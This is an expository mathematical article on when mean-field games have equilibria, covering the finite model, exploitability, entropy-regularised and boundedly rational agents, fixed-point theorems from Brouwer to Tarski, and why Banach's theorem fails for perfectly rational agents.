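# When mean-field games with boundedly rational or regularised agents have an equilibrium

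## Mean-field games and equilibrium as a fixed point

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of strategic behaviour in a very large population. The decision-makers, called agents, are all alike, and each cares about the others only through their overall distribution. For example, a driver choosing a route wants to know how full each road is but doesn't need to know who the other drivers are. Researchers use these models to study crowd movement, road traffic, epidemics, energy markets and finance.

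The main thing to find in a mean-field game is an equilibrium. *Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey by Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), gives the example of people laying out towels on a beach. Everyone wants to be near the ice cream stall and away from the crowd, so the reward for a spot falls with its distance from the stall and with the logarithm of the density of people there. If everyone expects the sand beside the stall to be packed, they spread out and leave it half empty, so the expectation turns out wrong. An equilibrium is a distribution of towels that results when everyone expects it and picks the best spot given that expectation. It is a fixed point of the map from the expected distribution to the resulting one, meaning that the map sends it to itself.

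### Origins, and why infinitely many agents are easier than many

Two groups introduced the theory independently. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came from control engineering and studied systems in which any one agent has a negligible influence on any other, while the population as a whole has a large one. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, were interested in economics and finance, with very many "rational players" who respond to aggregate information. They took the name from statistical physics, where an average field replaces the separate forces between particles. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, trace the discrete-time version back to the anonymous sequential games of Jovanovic and Rosenthal. Economists had also long studied games with a continuum of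 players, one for each real number between 0 and 1. A mean-field game instead models a single representative agent facing a distribution, which avoids the difficulty of defining uncountably many independent random variables.

The infinite population approximates a large finite one, and the approximation works because of the law of large numbers. If 100 agents each toss a fair coin to decide between left and right, the share that goes left has a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 10,000 agents, it is half a point. In the limit, the distribution of the population is no longer random, so an agent who knows the rule that the others follow can work out the distribution in advance and learns nothing more by watching them. One agent's change of state moves the distribution by at most 1/N, where N is the number of agents, so this influence also disappears in the limit.

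Laurière and colleagues distinguish two ways to make the link between N-agent games and mean-field games precise. The first is to try to show that equilibria of the N-agent games converge to an equilibrium of the mean-field game as N grows. The second is to have N agents play the mean-field equilibrium and work out how much any one of them could gain by deviating. The second is usually easier to prove, and it doesn't require the N-agent game to have an equilibrium. In *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cui and Koeppl (2021) prove a result of the second kind for finite games. They show that if rewards and transition probabilities depend continuously on the population's distribution, the possible gain falls below any chosen threshold once N is large enough.

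Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show that the gain from deviating shrinks like 1/√N, but with a factor that can grow exponentially in the length of the game. They also construct a game with six states and two actions in which this exponential growth occurs. In its mean-field equilibrium, the population stays evenly split between two sides. A finite population starts off balance by about 1/√N, and the transition rules magnify the imbalance roughly fivefold every two steps. After on the order of log N steps, all the agents are on one side, and the equilibrium policy is a poor guide to what any of them should do. This cannot happen when the transition probabilities don't depend on the population, because then a single step never magnifies a difference between two distributions.

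### The finite model and its two maps

Most of the theory is easiest to see in a model with finitely many states and actions and a finite number of time steps. It has these parts:

- a finite set of states $x$ and a finite set of actions $a$;
- times $t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$, where $T$ is the horizon;
- a starting distribution $\mu_0$ over states;
- a transition kernel $p(x'\mid x,a,\mu)$, the probability that an agent in state $x$ who takes action $a$ moves to $x'$ when the population has distribution $\mu$;
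- a reward $r(x,a,\mu)$, which agents want to maximise.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_t(a\mid x)$ of each action in each state at each time. A mean-field flow $\mu = (\mu_0,\dots,\mu_{T-1})$ gives the distribution of the population over states at each time. Agents condition only on their own state and the time. Because the flow is deterministic, they would gain nothing by conditioning on other information, although they could in a game with few players.

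Two maps connect policies and flows. The population map $\Psi$ takes a policy to the flow that results when everyone uses it. It works forward from the start:

$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_{x}\mu_t(x)\sum_{a}\pi_t(a\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t).$$

At each step, the policy splits the share of the population in each state by action, and the transition kernel distributes each part over the next states. Each policy therefore yields exactly one flow.

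The response map $\Phi$ goes the other way, from a flow to the policies that agents choose when they face it. Once the flow is fixed, a single agent has an ordinary planning problem with no game left in it, and the standard method is to work backward from the end. Let $Q_t(x,a)$ be the most that an agent can collect from time $t$ on, starting in $x$ with action $a$. At the last step this is just the reward, $Q_{T-1}(x,a)=r(x,a,\mu_{T-1})$, and before that

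$$Q_t(x,a)=r(x,a,\mu_t)+\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t)\,\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(x',a').$$

For perfectly rational agents, $\Phi(\mu)$ is the set of all policies that give positive probability only to actions with the highest $Q_t(x,a)$. This set can contain more than one policy because, when two actions tie for the highest value, any mixture of them is also a best response.

A mean-field equilibrium is a pair $(\pi,\mu)$ with

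$$\pi\in\Phi(\mu)\quad\text{and}\quad \mu=\Psi(\pi).$$

The first condition is optimality and the second is consistency. Substituting one into the other gives $\pi\in\Phi(\Psi(\pi))$, so an equilibrium policy is a fixed point of the composition $\Phi\circ\Psi$. Huang and colleagues used this structure in continuous time in 2006, with a "best response map" followed by a "measure-flow inducing map". The difficulty is that the two recursions run in opposite directions. An agent needs to know the whole future flow to choose an action at time 0, but that flow depends on what agents choose at time 0.

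The definition above requires the policy to be optimal in every state. Some definitions require only that it maximise expected reward from the starting distribution, which leaves it unconstrained in states that no agent reaches. Both give the same equilibrium flows, because a policy can be made optimal in unreached states without changing the flow.

The agent treats $\mu$ as given when choosing a policy. A planner who chose one policy for the whole population would let $\mu$ change with it, and would often choose differently. So proving that an equilibrium exists does not show that it is a good outcome. Laurière and colleagues describe a mean-field prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators earn three times the share of cooperators minus the share of defectors, while defectors earn four times the share of cooperators. Defecting always earns more, so in equilibrium everyone defects and earns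 0, although everyone would earn 3 if all cooperated.

### A flow from a fixed start, or a stationary distribution

The definition above starts the population at a given $\mu_0$ and follows it. Much of the literature studies a different object, the stationary equilibrium. There the game has no end, agents discount the future by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step (or care about their long-run average reward, as in the model of Akbaş and colleagues), and the population has a single distribution $\mu$ that reproduces itself from one step to the next:

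$$\mu(x')=\sum_{x}\mu(x)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,a,\mu).$$

Individual agents may keep moving between states while the distribution stays constant. The starting distribution is part of the solution, not specified in advance. This is simpler because agents can use one rule for all times. In the fixed-start game, the best rule generally changes with time, even if the rewards and the kernel don't, because the distribution changes.

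The population map $\Psi$ is harder to compute in the stationary setting. From a fixed initial distribution, it is a finite calculation with one answer. In the stationary setting, $\mu$ appears on both sides, so computing $\Psi$ is itself a fixed-point problem and may have many solutions. For example, if there are two rooms and the policy is to stay put, every division of the population between the rooms is stationary. *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2019) therefore defines an equilibrium as a pair of distribution and strategy, because one strategy can have several stationary distributions and one distribution can have several optimal strategies. Existence and uniqueness proofs for flows do not automatically carry over to stationary equilibria.

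### The left-right game and its coordination twin

Cui and Koeppl use a game small enough to work out by hand. It has three states (centre, left and right) and two time steps. Everyone starts in the centre. At time 0 each agent picks left or right and moves there with certainty. At time 1 each agent receives a penalty equal to the share of the population on the same side.

Write $p$, without arguments, for the share that goes left, so $p=\mu_1(\text{left})$. The backward recursion takes one line. The value of going left at time 0 is $-p$ and the value of going right is $-(1-p)$. The action at time 1 has no effect on anything, so any choice there is optimal. That detail matters when one counts equilibria: two policies that differ only at time 1 are different policies with the same flow. (In their numerical experiments Cui and Koeppl use a lopsided version, with twice the penalty on the right.)

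Reversing the sign of the reward gives a coordination version of the game. The states, timing and moves stay the same, but an agent now earns the share of the population on its own side, so the reward is $p$ on the left and $1-p$ on the right. Cui and Koeppl mention a situation of this type, in which a herd could settle on any one of several hunting grounds. The two games have the same population map and equally smooth rewards, and differ only in whether sharing a side with others lowers or raises an agent's reward.

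They also make it easy to see how far a policy is from equilibrium. The usual measure is exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to the policy. With $J(\pi',\mu)$ for the expected total reward of an agent who uses $\pi'$ against the flow $\mu$, it is

$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\Psi(\pi))-J(\pi,\Psi(\pi)).$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no agent can gain by deviating. If everyone in the left-right game goes left with probability 3/4, the average penalty is 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.625. A deviator who always goes right has a penalty of 0.25, so the exploitability is 0.375. In the coordination version of the game, the same policy earns an average reward of 0.625 and a deviator who always goes left earns 0.75, so the exploitability is 0.125.

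*Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020) warns that exploitability scales with the rewards, so its absolute size can't be meaningfully compared across games. If the penalties in the left-right game double, for example, the exploitability doubles to 0.75 although nobody behaves differently. Within one game, exploitability is very useful. Cui and Koeppl note that a policy's exploitability in the mean-field game is also, up to an error that vanishes as N grows, the most an agent could gain in the corresponding N-agent game.

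### Agents who are not perfectly rational

So far, the agents always find the best action, however small its advantage. But people have limited information, time and patience for calculation. There are two main ways to model these limits.

A regularised agent maximises reward minus a penalty on its policy. In each state the penalty is $\alpha\,\Omega(\pi_t(\cdot\mid x))$, where the regulariser $\Omega$ is a convex function of the action probabilities and the temperature $\alpha$ sets its weight. The standard regulariser is negative entropy, $\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid x)\log\pi_t(a\mid x)$. With two actions, it is zero for an agent who always takes the same action and about −0.69 for one who chooses each with equal probability, so the agent gives up a little reward to stay unpredictable. The best response is then a softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and better actions more.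 At $\alpha=0$ the agent is perfectly rational.

A boundedly rational agent, in the broader sense, falls short of the optimum because of some limit on perception or planning. Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2024) model two such limits in *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games*. In the first, agents see the value of each action with random noise added and pick whichever looks best, which leads to a quantal response equilibrium. In the second, agents plan only a few steps ahead, take the first step, and plan again.

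The two approaches overlap. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) cites the known result that noisy choice is equivalent to adding a strictly convex regulariser to the objective. But an economist may include the noise as a claim about how people behave, while someone computing an equilibrium may add the entropy term only to stabilise the calculation. The equivalence does not cover short-sighted planning, because that changes which future rewards the agent counts.

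In all these cases only $\Phi$ changes, not the population map, and an equilibrium is still a policy and a flow that reproduce each other. But the change in $\Phi$ can be drastic. In the left-right game, a perfectly rational agent switches from always choosing right to always choosing left as $p$ falls past one half, while an entropy-regularised agent shifts gradually.

### Existence, uniqueness and computation

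An equilibrium exists if the composed map has at least one fixed point. For the finite model with perfectly rational agents, Cui and Koeppl use a classical fixed-point theorem to prove that there is one in the space of policies, assuming only that the rewards and the kernel are continuous. Their proof gives no procedure for finding it.

Uniqueness requires more than continuity, since the left-right game and its twin are both continuous but differ in whether the population has one possible outcome or several. When there are several equilibria, the model can't be used to predict which one the population will reach. A uniqueness claim must also specify whether it concerns the policy or the flow, because the idle action at time 1 gives the left-right game many equilibrium policies for each equilibrium flow.

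The obvious way to compute an equilibrium is to guess a flow, compute the response, compute the flow that the response produces, and repeat. This isn't guaranteed to converge, even when an equilibrium exists and is unique. Other methods may do better, but Yardim and colleagues show that in general the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with finitely many players, for which computer scientists expect no fast algorithm.

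If the composed map is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two flows by at most a fixed factor below one, then exactly one equilibrium flow exists and repeated application of the map converges to it. Strong enough regularisation can make the map a contraction in games where it otherwise would not be, but the temperature required may be high enough to move the equilibrium well away from that of the original game.

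## Existence when agents are perfectly rational

For perfectly rational agents, an equilibrium policy is a best response to the flow it produces, $\pi\in\Phi(\Psi(\pi))$. Existence proofs use a general fixed-point theorem, and the choice of theorem determines which games the proof covers.

### The fixed-point theorems

Let $K$ be a non-empty set in finite-dimensional space that is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from $K$ to itself has a fixed point. The proof is simple in one dimension. If $f$ maps $[0,1]$ continuously to itself, then $f(x)-x$ is at least 0 at the left end and at most 0 at the right end, so it equals 0 at some point, which is a fixed point of $f$.

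None of the assumptions can be dropped. The step function that equals 1 on $[0,\tfrac12]$ and 0 on $(\tfrac12,1]$ isn't continuous and has no fixed point. The function $x+1$ on the real line has none because the line is unbounded, and $x/2$ on $(0,1]$ has none because the interval is missing its endpoint 0. A circle without its interior isn't convex, and a quarter-turn moves every point on it.

Schauder's theorem extends this to infinite-dimensional normed spaces: a continuous map from a non-empty compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. Compactness is now a much stronger condition than being closed and bounded. Take all infinite sequences whose squares sum to at most 1, and the map

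$$f(x_1,x_2,\dots)=\left(\sqrt{1-\lVert x\rVert^2},\,x_1,\,x_2,\dots\right).$$

This set is closed, bounded and convex, and the map is continuous. But every output has norm 1, so a fixed point would also have norm 1. Its first entry would then be 0, so its second would be 0 too, and so on for every entry, which contradicts the norm being 1.

A best response need not be unique, so game theory needs a theorem for set-valued maps, which assign a whole set $F(x)$ to each point $x$. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, supplied one and used it to rederive John von Neumann's theorems about games and economics. Let $K$ again be non-empty, compact and convex in finite-dimensional space. Suppose that every $F(x)$ is a non-empty convex subset of $K$ and that $F$ has a closed graph:

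$$x_n\to x,\quad y_n\in F(x_n),\quad y_n\to y\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y\in F(x).$$

Then some point satisfies $x\in F(x)$.

To see why the values must be convex, let $F(x)=\{1\}$ for $x<\tfrac12$, $F(x)=\{0\}$ for $x>\tfrac12$ and $F(\tfrac12)=\{0,1\}$. The graph is closed, but $F(\tfrac12)$ is not convex and $F$ has no fixed point. Setting $F(\tfrac12)=[0,1]$ instead makes $\tfrac12$ a fixed point. The step function from above shows why the graph must be closed. Its values are single points and therefore convex, but its graph is not closed, because the inputs $\tfrac12+\tfrac1n$ all have the value 0 while their limit $\tfrac12$ has the value 1.

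Kakutani's proof approximates $F$ by continuous functions. When $K$ is a triangle, the proof divides it into small triangles, picks any point of $F(v)$ at each corner $v$, and interpolates linearly in between. The resulting function is continuous, so it has a fixed point $x_n$ by Brouwer's theorem. This point is a weighted average of the corners of its small triangle and also, with the same weights, of the points picked at those corners. As the triangles shrink, compactness gives a subsequence along which the $x_n$, the weights and the picked points all converge. The corners converge to the same limit $x$ as the $x_n$, so the limits of the picked points are in $F(x)$ because $F$ has a closed graph. Since $x$ is a weighted average of those limits and $F(x)$ is convex, $x$ is in $F(x)$ too.

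Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, as Ky Fan did in the same year. The conditions on the set and the map stay the same, and the space must be Hausdorff and locally convex, as all normed spaces are. Without compactness, the shift map on sequences is again a counterexample, because an ordinary function is a set-valued map whose values each contain one point.

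Banach's theorem needs neither compactness nor convexity. It requires a complete metric space, which is one where every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to each other has a limit in the space. The map must be a contraction: for some fixed $c<1$,

$$d(f(x),f(y))\le c\,d(x,y)\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

If $f$ maps a nonempty complete metric space to itself and multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a constant $c<1$, then it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application of $f$ converges to it from any starting point. A single $c<1$ must work for all pairs of points. On $[1,\infty)$, the function $x+1/x$ brings any two points closer together, but by a factor that approaches 1 as the points grow, and it has no fixed point. Completeness is also needed, since $x/2$ is a contraction on $(0,1]$ but its only possible fixed point, 0, is not in that set.

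Tarski's theorem uses order instead of distance. A complete lattice is a partially ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, such as $[0,1]$ with its usual order. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every increasing function from a complete lattice to itself, continuous or not, has a largest and a smallest fixed point.

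To prove this, let $u$ be the least upper bound of all $x$ with $f(x)\ge x$. Each such $x$ satisfies $x\le f(x)\le f(u)$, so $u\le f(u)$. Applying $f$ again gives $f(u)\le f(f(u))$, so $f(u)$ is one of these points and can't exceed $u$. Hence $f(u)=u$.

The step function from above is decreasing and has no fixed point, so the theorem fails without monotonicity. It also fails without completeness. The map $x \mapsto (x+1)/2$ on $[0,1)$ is increasing but has no fixed point, because the only solution of $x = (x+1)/2$ is the missing endpoint $1$. Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, proved the converse of the theorem, that a lattice is complete if every increasing map from it to itself has a fixed point.

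### Berge's maximum theorem

To apply Kakutani's theorem to a game, one has to show that the best-response map has a closed graph. Claude Berge's maximum theorem (1959) does this for optimisation problems in general. Let $f(x,a)$ be continuous in a parameter $x$ and a choice $a$ together, with the choice coming from a compact set $A$. (The set may also vary continuously with $x$.) Write

$$V(x)=\max_{a\in A}f(x,a),\qquad M(x)=\{a\in A: f(x,a)=V(x)\}.$$

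By the theorem, the best value $V$ is continuous, each set of best choices $M(x)$ is non-empty and compact, and $M$ has a closed graph. If $A$ isn't compact, there may be no best choice, as when $f(x,a)=a$ and $A=[0,1)$.

The graph is closed because $f$ is continuous. Suppose $x_n\to x$ and $a_n\to a$, where each $a_n$ is a best choice at $x_n$. Then $f(x_n,a_n)\ge f(x_n,b)$ for any alternative $b$. Letting $n\to\infty$ gives $f(x,a)\ge f(x,b)$, so $a$ is a best choice at $x$.

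The best choice may still jump as $x$ changes. If $f(x,a)=xa$ and $A=[-1,1]$, the best value $|x|$ is continuous, but the best choice is $-1$ for negative $x$ and $1$ for positive $x$, and every choice is equally good at $x=0$. The theorem also does not make $M(x)$ convex. If $A=\{-1,1\}$ in the same example, $M(0)=\{-1,1\}$, which is not convex. Convexity must therefore be proved separately for each game. If the best choice is always unique, $M(x)$ is automatically convex and the closed graph makes the choice a continuous function of $x$, which is why regularisers help.

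### The proof for finite games

A finite mean-field game has finitely many states and actions, so its rewards and transition probabilities can be discontinuous only in the population's distribution. Cui and Koeppl assume that both are continuous in that distribution and apply Kakutani's theorem to the map $B(\pi)=\Phi(\Psi(\pi))$, which takes a policy $\pi$ to the set of policies that are optimal against the flow $\pi$ produces.

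The domain of this map is the set of all policies. A policy specifies one probability distribution over actions for each state and time. The distributions over a finite set of actions form a simplex (a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three), which is compact and convex. The set of policies is a product of such simplices, so it is also compact and convex. Cui and Koeppl describe it as a single simplex, which isn't quite right. Their argument still holds, because Kakutani extended the theorem from a simplex to any closed, bounded and convex set.

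Next, $B(\pi)$ must be non-empty. The policy $\pi$ produces exactly one flow. The backward recursion against that flow compares finitely many actions in each state at each time, so at least one is best. Choosing a best action for every state and time gives a policy in $B(\pi)$.

For convexity, Cui and Koeppl prove a lemma that describes $B(\pi)$ exactly. A policy $\pi'$ is optimal at every state and time if and only if

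$$\pi'_t(a\mid x)>0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a\in\arg\max_{a'}Q_t(x,a').$$

One direction follows by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy gives positive probability to an inferior action somewhere, and consider the last time this happens. From the next step on, the policy earns the optimal value, so using the inferior action lowers its value at that state below the optimum. The other direction follows by backward induction. The condition applies to each state and time separately, so $B(\pi)$ is a product of sets, each containing all distributions over the best actions in one state at one time. Averaging two such distributions gives another, so each set is convex and so is the product. In *Discrete mean field games* (2009), agents choose their transition probabilities directly, and the optimal choices likewise form one convex set per state.

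The last step is to show that $B$ has a closed graph. The population map $\Psi$ is continuous because it consists of sums and products of continuous functions. Each $Q_t(x,a)$ is also continuous in the flow, since taking a maximum preserves continuity. Berge's theorem then gives the closed graph at each state and time, and Cui and Koeppl also prove it directly. Suppose $\pi_n\to\pi$ and $\pi'_n\to\pi'$, with $\pi'_n\in B(\pi_n)$, but at some state and time $\pi'$ gives positive probability to an action $a$ whose value is $\delta>0$ below that of the best action $a'$. For large $n$, continuity keeps each of the two action values within $\delta/2$ of its limit, so $a'$ is still strictly better than $a$. The policy $\pi'_n$ must therefore give $a$ probability zero, which contradicts the convergence of these probabilities to a positive number.

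Kakutani's theorem now supplies a policy $\pi^*\in B(\pi^*)$. Together with its flow $\Psi(\pi^*)$, it is a mean-field equilibrium.

In the left-right game, where agents earn minus the share of the population on their own side, only the probability $s$ of going left at time 0 matters. The best-response map and its counterpart in the coordination version are:

| Probability of left, $s$ | Best responses, left-right game | Best responses, coordination version |
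|---|---|---|
| below $\tfrac12$ | $\{1\}$ | $\{0\}$ |
| exactly $\tfrac12$ | $[0,1]$ | $[0,1]$ |
| above $\tfrac12$ | $\{0\}$ | $\{1\}$ |

Both maps satisfy every condition of the theorem. The left-right game has one fixed point, at $s=\tfrac12$, and the coordination version has three, at 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1.

### Where the convexity comes from

The objective of a multi-stage game isn't concave in the policy, so we can't use concavity to show that the set of best responses is convex, as we can in many economic models. Suppose an agent earns 1 for taking a certain action twice in a row and nothing otherwise. If the agent takes that action with probability $s$ at time 0 and $u$ at time 1, the expected reward is $su$. This is 0 at $s=u=0$ and 1 at $s=u=1$, but only ¼ at the midpoint, where a concave function would be at least ½.

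If best responses only have to be optimal from the starting distribution, the set of best responses may not be convex, and Kakutani's theorem then does not apply. Suppose agents move left or right at time 0, and at time 1 can work for a reward of 1 or idle for nothing, whichever side they are on. One policy goes left, works on the left and would idle on the right. Another goes right, works on the right and would idle on the left. Both earn 1, the maximum. Their average goes to each side half the time and then works only half the time, so it earns ½ and is not optimal. Requiring optimality at every state and time excludes both policies and leaves those that work on both sides, which form a convex set.

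An alternative is to describe behaviour by its occupation measure, the joint distribution of states and actions that it generates. Let $\eta_t(x,a)$ be the probability that an agent is in state $x$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$. For a fixed population flow $\mu$, the possible occupation measures are the non-negative solutions of

$$\sum_a\eta_0(x,a)=\mu_0(x),\qquad \sum_{a}\eta_{t+1}(x',a)=\sum_{x,a}\eta_t(x,a)\,p(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t),$$

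and the expected total reward is

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{x,a}\eta_t(x,a)\,r(x,a,\mu_t).$$

The constraints and the objective are linear in $\eta$, so the agent's problem is a linear programme and its solutions form a convex set. The product $su$ in the first example becomes a single number, the probability of being on course for the reward at time 1 and taking the action again.

Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras (2026), in *Beyond Nominal Equilibria*, set out how to translate between the two descriptions. To get the occupation measure from a policy, multiply the probability of each state by the policy's action probabilities. To go back, divide:

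$$\pi_t(a\mid x)=\frac{\eta_t(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\eta_t(x,a')}$$

wherever the denominator is positive, and choose any action probabilities in states that the agent never reaches. Averaging occupation measures is thus a different operation from averaging policies, because it gives each policy more weight in the states that the policy visits more often. In the working-and-idling game, the average of the two occupation measures belongs to an agent who goes to either side with equal probability and always works. That agent earns the full 1.

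In the model of Jeloka and colleagues, transition probabilities don't depend on the population, so the set of possible occupation measures is the same for every flow $\mu$. In general, the set changes with $\mu$, but the agent's problem is still linear as long as $\mu$ stays fixed while the agent optimises. The problem is generally not linear for a planner whose choice also changes $\mu$.

The order of composition also matters. In $\Phi\circ\Psi$, the set-valued map $\Phi$ is applied last, so the composition inherits its convex values. The reverse composition, $\Psi\circ\Phi$, acts on flows, and its values may not be convex because $\Psi$ can map a convex set of policies to a curved set of flows. For example, let a share $p$ of the population go left, and let each agent on the left then move to a further room with probability $p$. If all rewards are zero, every policy is a best response.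 The resulting flows have a share $p$ on the left at time 1 and $p^2$ in the further room at time 2. The pairs $(p, p^2)$ lie on a parabola that does not contain the midpoint of any two distinct pairs, so the set of flows is not convex.

Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, avoid the problem with a technique from Jovanovic and Rosenthal's work on anonymous sequential games. Their map takes one state-action flow $\nu$ to a set of state-action flows $\nu'$. In the notation of the finite model, with $\mu_t(x)=\sum_a\nu_t(x,a)$, each $\nu'$ must start from $\mu_0$ and satisfy two conditions:

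$$\sum_a\nu'_{t+1}(x',a)=\sum_{x,a}p(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t)\,\nu_t(x,a),$$

$$\nu'_t(x,a)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ a\text{ is a best action in }x\text{ at time }t\text{ against }\mu.$$

The right-hand side of the equation contains only the old flow $\nu$, so it fixes the state distributions of $\nu'$ and leaves only the split between actions to choose. Averaging two candidates $\nu'$ preserves both conditions, so the set of candidates is convex. It is also nonempty, because the whole share in each state can go to a best action there. In general, $\nu'$ isn't the occupation measure of any single policy against $\mu$, since its state distribution at one step needn't be the one that $\nu'$ at the previous step would produce. At a fixed point $\nu'=\nu$, so the steps are consistent, and dividing by the state probabilities gives an equilibrium policy.

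Because Saldi and colleagues study discounted costs over infinitely many time steps, their flows are in an infinite-dimensional space even when the state space is finite. They therefore need Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem. Saldi and colleagues' existence theorem also covers infinite state spaces, under growth conditions on the costs and transitions. *Markov-Nash equilibria in mean-field games under model uncertainty* (2024) applies the same steps to a finite horizon with uncertain transition probabilities.

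A similar argument works for stationary equilibria, where one policy can have many stationary distributions and $\Psi$ is itself set-valued. *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards* proves existence for agents who maximise their long-run average reward. The proof uses joint distributions of states and actions that are stationary and achieve the best possible average reward. Both requirements are linear once the population is fixed, so convexity is again immediate. The closed graph is harder to prove because it relies on the best average reward varying continuously with the population, which can fail without further assumptions. For example, an agent who leaves a bad state with a tiny probability per step eventually gets out, but one who leaves with probability zero stays forever, so their long-run averages can be far apart.

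Continuous-time games with finitely many states raise the same issue. According to *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019), the usual argument through the best-response map fails when the cost isn't strictly convex. The paper instead looks for a fixed point among trajectories of the population's distribution. This proves that an equilibrium exists in every such game whose costs are continuous in the distribution and whose transition rates are Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most a constant times the change in the distribution.

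### Two ways to lose the equilibrium

Suppose agents in the left-right game must use deterministic policies, which pick one action with certainty in each state at each time. All agents use the same policy, so either everyone goes left or everyone goes right. Each agent then has a penalty of 1 that it could avoid by switching sides. Every deterministic policy therefore has exploitability 1, so no deterministic equilibrium exists. The best-response map is now the one with $F(\tfrac12)=\{0,1\}$, which has a closed graph but whose values aren't all convex.

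A mean-field equilibrium requires agents in the same state to follow the same policy. This excludes the case where half the population always goes left and the other half always goes right, even though the flow would be the equilibrium flow and no one would gain by deviating. Randomisation lets identical agents split evenly. It isn't always necessary, since the coordination version has two deterministic equilibria, one where everyone goes left and one where everyone goes right.

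The other failure is worse, because randomisation doesn't fix it. Consider a game with the same states and moves as the left-right game but different rewards. The reward for going left is 1 if at most half the population goes left and −1 otherwise, and the reward for going right is always 0. If the share $p$ going left is at most one half, every agent strictly prefers left, so $p$ should be 1. If $p$ is above one half, every agent strictly prefers right, so $p$ should be 0. No value of $p$ is consistent with the agents' best response to it, so the game has no equilibrium.

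The policies still form a compact convex set, and every set of best responses is non-empty and convex. The only condition that fails is the closed graph, because the best-response map is the same step function to which Brouwer's theorem did not apply. For $p\le\tfrac12$, the average reward is $p$ while a deviator who always goes left earns 1, so the exploitability is $1-p$. For $p>\tfrac12$, the average reward is $-p$ while a deviator who always goes right earns 0, so the exploitability is $p$. The exploitability is therefore at least ½ for every policy, so there isn't even a good approximate equilibrium.

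A continuous reward would guarantee an equilibrium. If the reward for going left falls linearly from 1 to −1 as $p$ rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, agents are indifferent at $p=\tfrac12+\varepsilon/2$, which is an equilibrium for every positive $\varepsilon$. But continuity is not necessary. If the reward for going left still jumps but equals 0 at $p=\tfrac12$, an even split is an equilibrium.

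When the number of agents $N$ is finite and even, the corresponding game does have an equilibrium in which every agent goes left with probability ½. An agent who goes left earns 1 if at most $N/2-1$ of the other $N-1$ agents do the same. By symmetry, this has probability ½, so going left earns 0 on average, the same as going right, and no agent gains by deviating. In the infinite population, the share on the left no longer fluctuates randomly. It is exactly one half under this policy, so going left earns 1 with certainty and is better than going right. With a discontinuous reward, the mean-field game can thus lack an equilibrium even though every finite game with an even number of agents has one.

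Jumps in the transition probabilities can have the same effect. For instance, agents on the left might move to a good room if at most half the population is on the left, and to a bad room otherwise. Cui and Koeppl call threshold rewards and dynamics, such as majority votes, an important case for future work.

### Why Banach's theorem does not apply

A proof through Banach's theorem would be more useful than one through Kakutani's, because it would also show that the equilibrium is unique and give a way to compute it. Much of the literature before Cui and Koeppl assumed that the composed map was a contraction, but they show that this is almost never true for finite games with perfectly rational agents.

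Iterating the map requires selecting a single best response to each flow. Call the selected policy $\phi(\mu)$, and let $\Gamma(\mu)=\Psi(\phi(\mu))$ be the flow it produces. A typical rule picks the first best action on a list, or splits the probability evenly among all the best actions. Either rule can produce only finitely many policies. The left-right game has three states, two times and two actions, so there are $2^6=64$ deterministic policies. With even splitting, there are three possibilities for each state and time (left, right or half and half), so there are $3^6=729$ policies. By the theorem, if $\phi$ takes values in a finite set of policies, then $\Gamma$ is either constant or not Lipschitz, so it can't be a contraction unless it is constant.

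The proof is short. Since $\phi$ selects from finitely many policies, $\Gamma$ has finitely many values. If it isn't constant, there is a smallest distance $\delta>0$ between two different values, and there are flows $\mu$ and $\mu'$ with $\Gamma(\mu)\ne\Gamma(\mu')$. Divide the line segment from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ into $N$ equal pieces, with endpoints $\mu^0,\dots,\mu^N$. The value of $\Gamma$ has to change somewhere along the way, so there is a piece whose two endpoints have different values. Those values are at least $\delta$ apart, while the endpoints are only $d(\mu,\mu')/N$ apart. Hence

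$$\frac{d(\Gamma(\mu^i),\Gamma(\mu^{i+1}))}{d(\mu^i,\mu^{i+1})}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta N}{d(\mu,\mu')}.$$

Since $N$ can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds this ratio. In the left-right game, the flows with shares 0.49 and 0.51 on the left are 0.02 apart, but the responses to them send everyone to opposite sides, a distance of 1, so the map magnifies the difference by a factor of 50. For shares of 0.499 and 0.501, the factor is 500.

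The same argument shows that $\Gamma$ isn't even continuous, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply either. $\Gamma$ can be constant, but then the agents aren't really reacting to each other. In the mean-field prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is the best response to everything, so the iteration finishes after one step.

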